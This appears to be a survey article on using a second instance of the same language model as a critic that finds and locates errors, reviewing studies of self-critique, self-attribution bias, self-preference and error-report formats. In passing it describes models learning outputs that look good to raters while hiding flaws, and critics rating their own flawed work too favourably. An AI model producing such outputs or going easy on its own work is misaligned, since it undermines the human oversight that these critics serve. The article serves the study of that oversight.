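# Using a second instance of the same language model as a critic to find and locate errors

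## One model in two roles

A large language model can review its own work if one run writes an answer, a proof or a piece of code and a second run, instructed to look for mistakes, lists any it finds. Developers use this method to catch errors before anyone relies on the output. AI safety researchers study it because people increasingly have to judge machine-written work that they cannot check unaided. This method is common in current systems for mathematical research. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model, which works in rounds with a generator, a verifier and a reviser. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares a similar agent, Rethlas, to "one mathematician and a referee".

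OpenAI trained the first critics of this kind. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) taught language models to criticize summaries, including summaries by the same models. A year later, several groups tried to get the same effect from prompts alone. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, ran a loop of criticism and revision, and Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, gave software agents verbal feedback on their own attempts. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself on general tasks through prompting alone. Some of the reported gains had depended on experimenters using the correct answers to guide the process. Large-scale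 training did help, as did trustworthy outside feedback such as the result of running the code. Later work has used both better-trained critics and much stronger models that need only a prompt.

### Two runs, two contexts

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, which turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model's context is all the text available to it at that moment, including the instructions, the user's question, any files, and whatever the model has already written in the conversation. An instance is one run of a model with its own context. Two instances of one model have the same weights, but neither has access to what the other has read or written.

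One instance, the generator, produces the work. A second instance, the critic, looks for errors in the work and returns a list of them, called an error report. Many papers call the critic a verifier.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime, which it is. GPT-4 answered that it is not, and supported the answer with the factorisation 13 × 745 = 9677. The true product is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it is not.

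Zhang and colleagues had already extracted the suspicious claim from the answer before asking the model a yes-or-no question about it. A critic has a harder job because it receives the whole answer and has to find the error. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) have their critic list a location and an issue for each finding. The location is a direct quotation from the solution, and the issue describes and classifies the problem. In this format, a report on the prime-number answer would quote "13 × 745 = 9677", give 9685 as the correct product, and label the line a critical error, a class that includes false calculations.

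### How much the two roles share

"The same model" can mean three rather different things, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

The strictest version uses the same frozen weights with two different prompts, one for the generator and one for the critic. Huang and Yang did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, using each model in both roles, and the procedure solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each model. They did not train a critic, so any skill the critic showed was already in the generator's weights.

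Developers can also train one model on both tasks together, as Saunders and colleagues did by mixing examples of answering, criticising answers and revising them. They noted that this leaves "no capability asymmetry" between the two roles, so they expected any mistake the model "knows about" when it answers to be available to it when it criticises.

The loosest version uses two models derived from one checkpoint, the saved weights from one point in a model's training. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes a critic of this kind, CriticGPT. Both CriticGPT and the ChatGPT model whose code it reviewed derive from GPT-4, but CriticGPT was trained further on many inputs that contained mistakes. Its weights therefore differ from the generator's, and it may catch errors that the generator cannot, though the two share a long training history.

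Real projects mix these versions. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a critic of mathematical proofs, then trained their proof generator starting from the critic's checkpoint. In later rounds they merged both abilities into one set of weights, and for their hardest tests they used a single final model in both roles.

A critic with unrelated weights falls outside this arrangement and is useful mainly as a comparison. For example, in *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a small separate model to criticise the outputs of GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size.

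### What a critic is not

Several other devices also evaluate a model's output, and the literature does not always keep them apart from critics.

A reward model, which scores outputs during training, returns a number without reasons. The models that Saunders and colleagues trained could do something similar. Asked whether an answer contained flaws, such a model assigned probabilities to "Yes" and "No", and the researchers computed a score from them:

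$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}]+\Pr[\text{No}]}$$

A score of 0.9 is good reason to distrust a summary, but the reader still has to find the fault. For that reason, the same team had the models write criticisms as a separate task. A critic may also produce a score. The critic that Shao and colleagues trained summarises the issues in a proof and then grades it 0, 0.5 or 1, and the grade is the generator's reward in training.

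A judge chooses between answers. MathArena, a group that tests models on mathematics competitions, had each model write 32 solutions to every Olympiad problem and then select the most promising one. Huang and Yang report that the three models they used scored between 21.4% and 38.1% with this method. If all 32 solutions are wrong, a judge can only return a wrong one, whereas an error report on any of them gives the generator something to fix.

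Self-correction within one conversation is the method most similar to using a separate critic. The model answers, is asked to review its answer, and answers again. During the review, its context includes the first answer as its own turn. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this "intrinsic self-correction" when the model relies only on its own abilities. A critic may also have no outside help, but its context need not contain the conversation that led to the answer. When Shao and colleagues asked their generator to write and assess a proof in one go, before training it to do so, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the separate critic easily found flaws.

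### Who reads the report

Early critic models wrote critiques for people to read. In OpenAI's published example, ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens files only inside the directory "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT highlighted the line and explained that the check is insecure because a user could bypass it with a similarly named directory. A programmer who had missed the flaw could quickly verify this explanation.

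People who oversee AI systems want such reports because companies train the systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The quality of the ratings limits this method, and McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues call the limit fundamental in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). If raters systematically overlook some kind of error, the model may learn to produce outputs that look good but contain it (OpenAI, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, 2022). In OpenAI's experiments, people who saw eight model-written criticisms of a model's summary found about 50% more flaws than people without help. When human writers had made summaries deliberately misleading, the share of readers who spotted the planted flaw rose from 27% to 45% with such help. The researchers acknowledged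 that summaries are easy to check, and the hope is that criticisms will also help with work that is hard to check. A former colleague of the team, introducing the paper on the Alignment Forum under the same title, considered this kind of help a critical step in the most realistic plans for aligning powerful systems.

The other reader of the critic's report is the generator, which can use it to revise its work. Here a report is good if it leads to a better draft. Akyürek and colleagues trained their critic on this measure, rewarding it according to how close GPT-3's revised output came to a reference answer. A generator may act on a bad objection that a person could ignore. Anthropic's *Best practices*, part of the documentation for its coding tool, warns that acting on every finding leads to needless layers of code and to tests for cases that cannot occur.

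### When the critic is wrong

A critic makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong output, and raises a false alarm when it reports an error that isn't there. Papers use conflicting names for these mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, treat acceptance as the positive outcome, so they call a false acceptance a "false positive". If detecting an error is the positive outcome instead, the same phrase means a false alarm. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by using the term "false-acceptance rate" for the share of wrong outputs that the critic passes. In its experiments, that rate was about 0.71 for Mistral-7B, a small open model.

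A single verdict on the whole output is too coarse for a report that lists many errors, so the usual measures are precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that the critic reports. If a proof contains four errors and the critic lists five, three of them real, its precision is 3/5 (60%) and its recall is 3/4 (75%). Pushing a critic to search harder tends to raise recall but lower precision, and OpenAI built a search procedure into CriticGPT that lets users choose the balance. Even an ordinary prompt can affect the results, since a reviewer told to look for gaps "will usually report some, even when the work is sound", according to Anthropic.

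### Can a model catch what it has just got wrong?

Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a model that understands a flaw could perhaps have avoided it, but they argue that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. In one of their test tasks, the model receives a logical formula made of many short clauses and has to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause holds. With nine variables there are 512 possible assignments, and a solver may have to try many of them. A critic can show that a proposed assignment fails by naming one clause that does not hold, and anyone can confirm the objection by looking up a few values. Saunders and colleagues concede that on other tasks, such as judging an answer about how to solve climate change, the critic may face economic questions as hard as the original one.

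The critic also has a narrower task. Huang and Yang instruct it to act as a verifier and forbid it to repair anything, so it does not have to work out how to solve the problem. A separate run also gives the critic its own supply of reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per query, and Huang and Yang observed that a first attempt at an Olympiad problem almost always used all of them.

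Some errors arise by chance. Software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a wrong token can appear even where the model gives the right one a higher probability. A second run may well not repeat such an error. But *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found that, in a task that required models to click on items in an image, a second call of the same model repeated 64% to 83% of the first call's errors. Although the second call redid the task rather than criticising an answer, the figures suggest that most of these errors came from something stable in the model.

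Huang and colleagues argued against self-correction by asking why a model that can correct itself does not give the correct answer at first. They reasoned that a well-trained model with a good prompt has already given its best response, and that a request for review adds text that may lead it to a worse one. Consistent with this, GPT-4 scored 95.5% on a set of school mathematics problems at first, 91.5% after one round of self-correction and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. These were 2023 models reviewing their own answers within one conversation, so the results are a weaker objection to a separate critic than the argument is.

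A newer form of the objection is that models trained to reason at length already check themselves while answering. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. They suspect that this leaves little for a second pass to find. That would help explain why, across their 37 models, checking by the same model brought smaller gains than checking by a different one. Another likely cause is that a model makes some of the same errors in both roles.

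Still, a model can make errors that it is able to recognise, and the prime-number experiment is the clearest evidence. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false supporting claims when shown them alone in a new session, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Random sampling did not cause these errors, because the researchers had the software pick the most probable token every time. They think the errors arose because GPT-4 began about 96% of its answers with "Yes" or "No", before any working, and the explanation then had to agree with that word. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted errors and found that models often failed to correct a mistake in what appeared to be their own output, though they could correct the same mistake when it came from outside. The benchmark's measure of this blind spot averaged 64.5%.

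## What the critic is shown, and why its context is kept separate

A model may miss a mistake in its own turn that it would correct if the mistake appeared elsewhere. Anyone who sets up a critic therefore has to decide where in the critic's context to put the work, and how much of the work's history to include.

### Four ways to present the same work

Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug and wants the fix checked. The quickest way is to ask the model, in one message, to write a patch (a set of changes to the program) and then rate it. The model then continues from the patch to the rating in the same turn, with everything that led to the patch still in its context. Shao and colleagues used a similar format, and their generator overrated its own proofs.

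The programmer can also wait for the patch and ask for a review in a new message. Chat software starts each message with a role label that shows whether the text came from the user, a tool, the operator's instructions or the model itself. Here the patch still carries the model's own label, and the earlier discussion stays in context. This method takes little extra computation because the server can reuse its stored calculations for the earlier text. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Attribution Bias* that this saving may tempt developers to accept a worse check.

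A third option is to open a new context and paste in the original request along with the patch. The patch is then part of the user's message, so it is no longer labeled as the model's output. The new context also leaves out the discussion and abandoned drafts, including any argument that might make a wrong line look reasonable. The critic can still compare the patch with the request.

Finally, the programmer can paste in the patch alone. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) proposes this version, partly because the input is short. Song puts a typical working session at more than 50,000 tokens and the finished work at 5,000 or fewer. Song cites earlier studies which found that models perform worse as their input grows and make less use of material in the middle of a long context.

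The drawback is that, without the request, the critic doesn't know what the programmer intended. It can still find a calculation that fails or two paragraphs that contradict each other. But the patch may not show that the list was supposed to run from newest to oldest, or that the code has to work on an old version of Python. The critic may then pass a patch that breaks such a requirement, or object to something the programmer asked for. For some work the critic must see the request, because it can't judge a proof, for example, without the statement of the theorem.

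Moving the patch from the conversation to a new context removes the role label, the discussion and most of the length at once. Comparing the two set-ups therefore doesn't show which change made the difference, so researchers have had to look for ways to make one change at a time.

### The same patch, rated in different positions

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, keeping the text under review the same but changing where it appeared in the conversation. They found that a model tends to rate an output more favourably when the conversation implies that the model produced it, and they called this self-attribution bias.

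Their clearest evidence comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and requests from software projects, with tests that show whether a patch works. The researchers picked problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be plausible. Each model wrote patches and rated their correctness on a ten-point scale. In one format, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single turn, and in another, the user asked for a rating after the turn in which the model wrote the patch. In the baseline, a user presented "a proposed code patch" in a new context.

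The researchers used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings told good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests has a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC was 0.99 when the rating was given in a new context, 0.92 when it came in the turn after the patch, and 0.89 when both came in the same turn. This means the wrong patch was rated above the correct one in about 1 pair in 100 in the new context and about 11 in 100 in the same-turn format. The models were judging their own patches in the new context too, so on this task moving the rating there was enough to recover nearly all of the lost accuracy.

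AUROC fell because the favourable position raised the ratings of wrong patches more than those of correct ones, and no threshold can fully correct for that. If every rating had risen by the same two points, AUROC would not have changed, and a developer could have compensated by requiring a higher score before accepting a patch.

Khullar and colleagues found that the gap often vanished when the patch came from another model, which should not happen if the baseline prompt simply invites a harsher reading. On code correctness, AUROC was 0.99 in both conversational formats when one model rated another's patches, even though the format still presented the patch as the rater's own earlier turn. A developer who tests a reviewer on ready-made patches will therefore measure 0.99, but get something closer to 0.9 when the reviewer rates its own patches in the same conversation.

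Telling the model who wrote the patch changed its ratings much less than placing the patch in the model's own turn. The researchers used patches with security holes and had the models rate them for risk rather than correctness. They presented the same patch as the model's own work, as another model's work or with no author named, always in a new context. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Removing the words "you wrote this" from a critic's prompt is therefore much less effective than moving the work to a new context.

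With Claude Sonnet 4, again on risk ratings of insecure code, a larger budget for hidden reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias either. The bias sometimes weakened with longer reasoning, perhaps because the added reasoning makes the situation less like the one in which the model wrote the patch.

The bias did not appear for every model in every setting, and the prompts were much simpler than the long sessions in which coding agents now work. AUROC also does not measure the content of a review, so a critic that reliably gives bad patches lower scores may still be unable to identify which line is wrong.

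### The self-correction blind spot

A rating that rises by a few points doesn't show whether the model could have corrected the mistake. Ken Tsui, an independent researcher, built *Self-Correction Bench* to distinguish errors a model lacks the knowledge to correct from errors it leaves uncorrected because it fails to use knowledge it has.

The test places the same wrong statement in one of two positions. In the external condition, the statement is part of the user's message and the model replies. In the internal condition, the experimenter writes the statement into the model's own turn, as though the model had produced it, and lets the model continue. In one published example, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. The model replied that the answer is 2 when the 3 was in the user's message, but added nothing when it was in the model's own turn.

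Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of the external success rate that disappears in the internal condition:

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{P(\text{correct final answer}\mid\text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct final answer}\mid\text{error in the user's message})}$$

For example, on a set of 286 trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when the error was in its own turn. The blind spot is 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%. The average of 64.5% covers 14 open models without special training in reasoning, tested on the trivial questions, school mathematics with planted errors, and harder problems with errors that a language model had really made.

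Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On the school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% reached when the error came from the user. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently correct most of these errors but needed something to trigger the correction.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant partly by training it on example answers, and people prefer polished examples. In five widely used collections, the median example contained no words like "Wait" or "However". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 5,306 examples from one of these reasoning collections, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%.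 The model improved on mathematical problems even though more than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so it probably learned a habit of correction rather than new mathematical knowledge. Models with full training in reasoning show little or no blind spot on this benchmark.

That last result does not necessarily contradict the finding that self-attribution bias persists in reasoning models, because the two experiments measure different things. A model may notice a planted mistake as it continues a calculation and still score its own finished patch too highly. The evidence from patches is more relevant to a critic, because a critic's job is closer to scoring a finished patch.

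Tsui also found some evidence about what happens inside a model. At each token a model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, which it uses to predict the next token. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of the planted error, averaged them separately for errors in the model's turn and errors in the user's turn, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction that tracks whose turn contains the error. Tsui then shifted the activations along this direction, towards the user's side, while the error stayed in the model's turn. On the school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A shift of the same size in a random direction left it at 1.9%. The same direction also worked on the other two sets of problems, and mostly worked in a second small model. It is only part of the explanation, because accuracy reached 65.2%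 when the error really was in the user's message, and adding "Wait" raises accuracy while hardly moving the activations along this direction.

The experiment is a limited guide to choosing a set-up for a critic. In the internal condition, the model continues writing without being asked to review anything. The comparison also mixes the change of label with the start of a new turn, as Tsui acknowledges.

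Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, closed much of this gap by including a request for review in every condition. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and kept only the tasks where the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some conditions, they also repeated the false claim verbatim as a user message, a calculator output or an entry in the system's memory. Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, explicitly identified the false claim in 16.7% of mathematics tasks when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, and in 70.0% when it also appeared as a memory entry. Presenting the claim in an outside role brought a significant improvement, of 23 to 93 percentage points, in ten of the 12 combinations of model and task.

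Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points, which suggests that drawing attention to the claim explains little of the effect. Setting the claim apart with neutral tags and no role label raised the rate to 40.0%, so part of the effect comes from having a boundary around the text and part from the label. The rate fell to 3.3% with one warning that the model's earlier thoughts might contain errors, and to zero with another.

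However, the accuracy of the final answers barely changed. Models often worked out the right value without mentioning that the earlier one was wrong. That is enough for a user who only wants the answer, but a critic has to report the error. Chen and colleagues therefore measured something close to a critic's job, although with only about 30 tasks per setting, all chosen because the model had already failed to correct itself. Models that usually flagged the error anyway had less room to improve. In a small check, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 identified the false claim every time, regardless of the label.

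Labeling text as coming from an outside source can also do harm. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim from memory in 3.3% of tasks under a neutral prompt, and in 70% when one added sentence told it to treat the memory as true and not to check it. A fresh context presumably helps little if its prompt presents the work as correct.

### A fresh session against the same session

Song compared all but the first of the four set-ups directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, 150 in all. One function, for example, counted Saturdays as business days. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions. One condition was a single review in the original session. Another added a second review in that session, to test whether any benefit of a fresh session might come merely from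 looking twice.

Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only if both are high. The table gives averages over the individual pieces, taken from the corrected second version of the paper.

| Condition | What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review, same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
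| Second review, same session | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session with the task | The original prompt and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session without the task | The work alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

The fresh session that saw only the work did significantly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). So the experiment supports only the narrow advice that someone who wants a second review should get it in a new session.

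The first version of the paper claimed much more, but it tested only the first of the three runs, in which the fresh session had an unusually high F1 of 37.2%. In the next two runs, the fresh session scored 25.0% and 23.7%, and another condition came first each time.

Another problem is that the session managing the experiment transcribed the reviews into data files and did not keep the model's raw output. Song later found that 92% of the findings in the third run of the single same-session review appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Song could not confirm that a reviewer had ever produced them, and excluded the run. That run had a low F1 of 19.4%, and including it would have made the fresh session significantly better than all three alternatives. Song describes the remaining runs as unverified, not as known to be clean, and the same caution applies to the one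 comparison that remained significant.

Language also complicates the comparison. The work and the original session's reviews were in Korean, but the fresh sessions reviewed in English. The model may review better in English, but the program that matched findings to planted errors compared words with a Korean list, so it may have undercounted the errors that the English reviews found. The direction of the net effect is unknown.

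The experiment is one of the few to test whether a critic should see the original request. Reviewers with the request did worse than reviewers without it, 23.8% against 28.6%, though the difference just missed significance (p = 0.057). Song suggests that even a bare description of what the user wanted may anchor the reviewer. This evidence is too weak to justify withholding the request, since many of the planted errors, like the Saturdays, are visible in the work itself and gave the request little chance to help. Background should matter most for errors of fit, where the work would fail in its intended environment. A single review in the original session caught 18% of these, a fresh session with the work alone caught 13%, and a fresh session that also had the request caught 9%. Song did not test these differences for significance, but they are consistent with the idea that a fresh session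 loses useful context, and they suggest that supplying the request doesn't restore it.

A fresh reviewer that lacks background could ask for it. Song (2026) tested this in *More Rounds, More Noise*, a follow-up using the same 30 pieces. The reviewer put questions to a separate session playing the author, then reviewed the piece again with the answers. A single review scored an F1 of 0.376, higher than in the earlier study mainly because Song had improved the matching program. Adding the questions and answers lowered F1 to 0.303. The reviewer found slightly more real errors, 3.0 per piece instead of 2.6, but false alarms rose from 5.2 to 8.5.

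Some of those false alarms came from reviewers who had the exchange with the author in their context and began to criticise the author's answers instead of the work. Telling them not to do this helped only a little. A second review that carried nothing over from the first scored lowest, at 0.263. This is partly because the scoring counts a repeated finding against precision, but actual false alarms also rose to 9.7 per piece.

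### Favouring one's own text

Self-attribution bias differs from self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own text over alternatives. Researchers measure self-attribution bias by changing the position of one output in the conversation, and self-preference by having a model compare several outputs, one of which is its own. The distinction matters for a critic because a new context removes the effect of the work's position but not any effect of its style or content.

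Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answers may have written better ones. Researchers therefore look at questions where the model's own answer is known to be worse, but *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out a flaw in this method. A model that got a question wrong may also be unable to judge answers to it. It will then choose more or less at random, and will appear biased whenever it picks its own wrong answer.

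To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues replace the model's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and ask again. They count only the extra support for its own answer as self-preference. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. When they applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, this kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

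Newer models still show the effect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order without the models' names. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the average rank the other seven gave them, by 1.22 places on average.

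Random choice can't explain this figure, because judges who guess would, on average, place everyone's answers in the middle. One possible explanation is that a model writes the kind of answer it also rates highly, whether or not it recognises the text as its own. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, the preference weakened slightly, by about a tenth of a place. So hiding the author's name does not remove self-preference. But the only standard of comparison here is the other models, so we can't tell from this result how often the favoured answers were medically worse.

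This evidence is indirect because a critic usually examines a single output rather than comparing two. A model may overlook weaknesses in reasoning that resembles its own. Any such leniency did little harm on the SWE-bench patches, since models in a new context distinguished their own good patches from their bad ones almost perfectly. It may matter more where no test can determine what is correct, as with medical advice.

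### What a new context cannot supply

Most of the large effects of position come from planted errors. A model is likely to recognise a planted error such as "1 + 1 = 3" if it would never have written it, but whatever led the model to make an error by itself may also lead a second instance to miss it.

Tsui checked this with actual errors that three small open models had made in mathematics and in questions of fact. The blind-spot formula is no use here because, by definition, the models had left all these errors uncorrected in their own turn. Tsui instead measured how many of them a model corrected when the same text came from a user. The share was between 4.3% and 10.8%, depending on the model and the collection. It was still only 10.5% to 12.5% when Tsui left out the hardest, competition-level problems from one collection.

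These numbers are far from the 64.5% blind spot on planted errors, and they are a better guide to what a new context can do for a weak model. Tsui treats them as a lower bound on the errors a model could have caught in its own work. The measure is also stricter than a critic's task, because the model must reach the right final answer, while a critic only has to show that something is wrong. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than current systems. The larger models that reviewed their own SWE-bench patches did much better in a new context, although they only had to score the patches.

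Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, argues on theoretical grounds that a fresh context only partly resets the blind spots that two instances of a model share. The experiments are consistent with this. Moving the work to a new context removes the leniency caused by its position in the original one, and gives the critic less to read. It is worth doing by default, with the task and any firm requirements included when correctness depends on them. But it does not give the critic knowledge that the generator lacked, which left the small models in Tsui's test with roughly nine in ten of their own errors uncorrected.

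## What an error report contains: location, reason and type

Once a critic has read the work, it has to describe each error in a form that the generator or a person can act on. Most published formats have room for a location, a reason and an error type. A three-step solution to a school problem about a train is enough to show how they differ:

1. The train covers 180 km in 2.5 hours.
2. Its speed is 74 km/h.
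3. At that speed, 360 km takes 4.86 hours.

The speed should be 72 km/h and the time 5 hours. The division in step 3 is correct for a speed of 74 km/h, so the slip in step 2 accounts for both wrong numbers. Any useful report has to identify step 2, but designers of critics disagree about what to do with step 3.

### Location

The simplest way to give an error's location is with a number. In *REFINER*, Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) trained a critic to report an error's type and, optionally, its position and a hint. Their generator wrote numbered equations, so a report could read "the operator in #0 is incorrect". The critic and the smaller of the two generators they trained for mathematics started from the same question-answering model, which had 220 million parameters. The critic also reviewed work by GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, with which it shared no base model.

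When a text has no numbered steps, software can number its sentences. *RLAC* (2025) does this with short biographies, using a generator and a critic that both start from the same Qwen3 model. The critic returns a reason, a sentence number, and the false claim in at most eight words, each on its own line. In the prompt's example, the critic reports sentence 2, explains that Einstein was born in Ulm, and restates the claim that he was born in New York City. To guard against errors the critic has invented, a program first tests whether the numbered sentence contains the restated claim, and only then checks the claim against Wikipedia.

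McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT. Its critiques can contain several comments, each attached to a passage quoted from the answer. Quotation works on text that isn't divided into steps, and software can check that the quoted words appear in the output, but the location is ambiguous if they appear more than once. Line numbers, which programmers often use in code review, avoid this ambiguity but become wrong when the generator inserts a line above the error.

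A critic can't locate a missing step by quoting it, because there are no words to quote. The *REFINER* critic's report that "an operator is missing", for example, gives no position. *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in its guidelines for the people who wrote examples to train a critic. In one example, a model has to decide whether Anne is rough. The text says that Anne is furry and that furry people are rough, but the model answers that Anne is rough because Anne is rough. Under these guidelines, the critique "Missing steps" is unacceptable because a reader can't tell where the steps are missing. The approved critique names the unsupported conclusion and the two statements that would have supported it. Shepherd was trained from LLaMA-7B, while some of the answers in its training examples came from larger models such as LLaMA-65B, so the critic and generator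 did not share a checkpoint.

A report of a contradiction needs to give two locations. If a manual gives a deadline of Monday in one chapter and Tuesday in another, neither sentence looks wrong by itself. A critic that can report only one step number will probably choose the later passage, because the conflict first becomes visible there, even if the earlier passage is the false one. Quoting both passages avoids this problem. Complex bugs pose a similar problem because they can involve many lines of a program. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate such bugs.

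### When one error spoils later steps

Step 3 of the train solution is a correct calculation from a false premise. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, counts a step as incorrect if it rests on an earlier error, so steps 2 and 3 both fail. In one of its tasks, the critic returns only the first incorrect step. For the train solution this is step 2, which the critic would report as 1 because the benchmark counts steps from zero.

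Huang and Yang gave their same-model critic more detailed rules. The critic must put every issue into one of two classes, and the class determines how the review continues.

A critical error breaks the logical chain of the proof. It may be a fallacy, such as subtracting one inequality from another as if they were equations, or a false statement, such as 2 + 3 = 6. The critic explains the error, states that it invalidates the current line of reasoning, and does not check any later step that relies on it. It must still look for and check any later parts of the solution that do not depend on the error, such as the other cases in a proof that treats several cases separately.

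A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete. Huang and Yang's example is a solution that swaps a limit and an integral without justifying the swap. The critic explains what is missing, states that it will assume the conclusion, and checks all the later steps on that assumption.

The difference makes sense because a gap may need only a few extra lines, and the later steps can then stay unchanged. After a critical error, the generator will probably have to rewrite the steps that depend on it, so objections to the old versions would be wasted.

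In the train solution, step 2 contains a critical error and the critic skips step 3. Suppose a fourth step converts 2.5 hours into 140 minutes. This conversion doesn't use the speed, so the critic still has to check it and report the error.

A report written under these rules is not a complete list of errors, because the critic skips steps that depend on an earlier error. Suppose the problem never says that the train keeps the same speed over the longer distance. Step 3 assumes that it does, which is a justification gap, but the critic will not report the gap because step 3 depends on step 2. The critic can report it only when reviewing a corrected draft.

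The rules also leave the critic to work out which steps depend on which. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) makes this a separate task. A model first lists each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. It then checks the step's mathematics in isolation and its logic against those premises. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and labels a step an accumulation error if it is valid in itself but has a faulty premise. An error that originates in the step is called a native error. In the train solution, step 2 is a native error and step 3 is an accumulation error.

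*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as incorrect if it uses an earlier error to reach a conclusion, and gives it the original error's type. A step that only restates the error counts as correct. If a model falsely reports a dog's bark and then uses the bark to choose an answer, both steps are labelled as errors about whether a sound exists. By this rule, step 3 of the train solution is a calculation error, although its own calculation is right.

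The table applies several of these formats and labelling rules to the train solution, including some designed for other kinds of work.

| Format or rule | Report on step 2 | Treatment of step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| *Hard2Verify* | The number 1, counting from zero | Incorrect by definition, but absent from the report |
| *RLAC* | Sentence 2, a reason, and the claim "the speed is 74 km/h" | Absent, because the critic reports one error only |
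| McAleese and colleagues | A comment on the quoted words "74 km/h" | No fixed rule; the critic may add a second comment |
| Huang and Yang | A quotation and the label "critical error" | No check, because it relies on step 2 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Mathematical error | Accumulation error |
| *AudioProcessBench* | Calculation error | Incorrect, with the type of the error in step 2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Arithmetic error, with the correct speed | A corrected final answer of 5 hours |

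A critic's measured accuracy depends on whether steps that rely on an earlier error also count as errors. Suppose step 2 contains an error and step 3 is wrong only because it relies on step 2. A critic that lists both steps has a precision of 100% if dependent steps count as errors and 50% if they do not.

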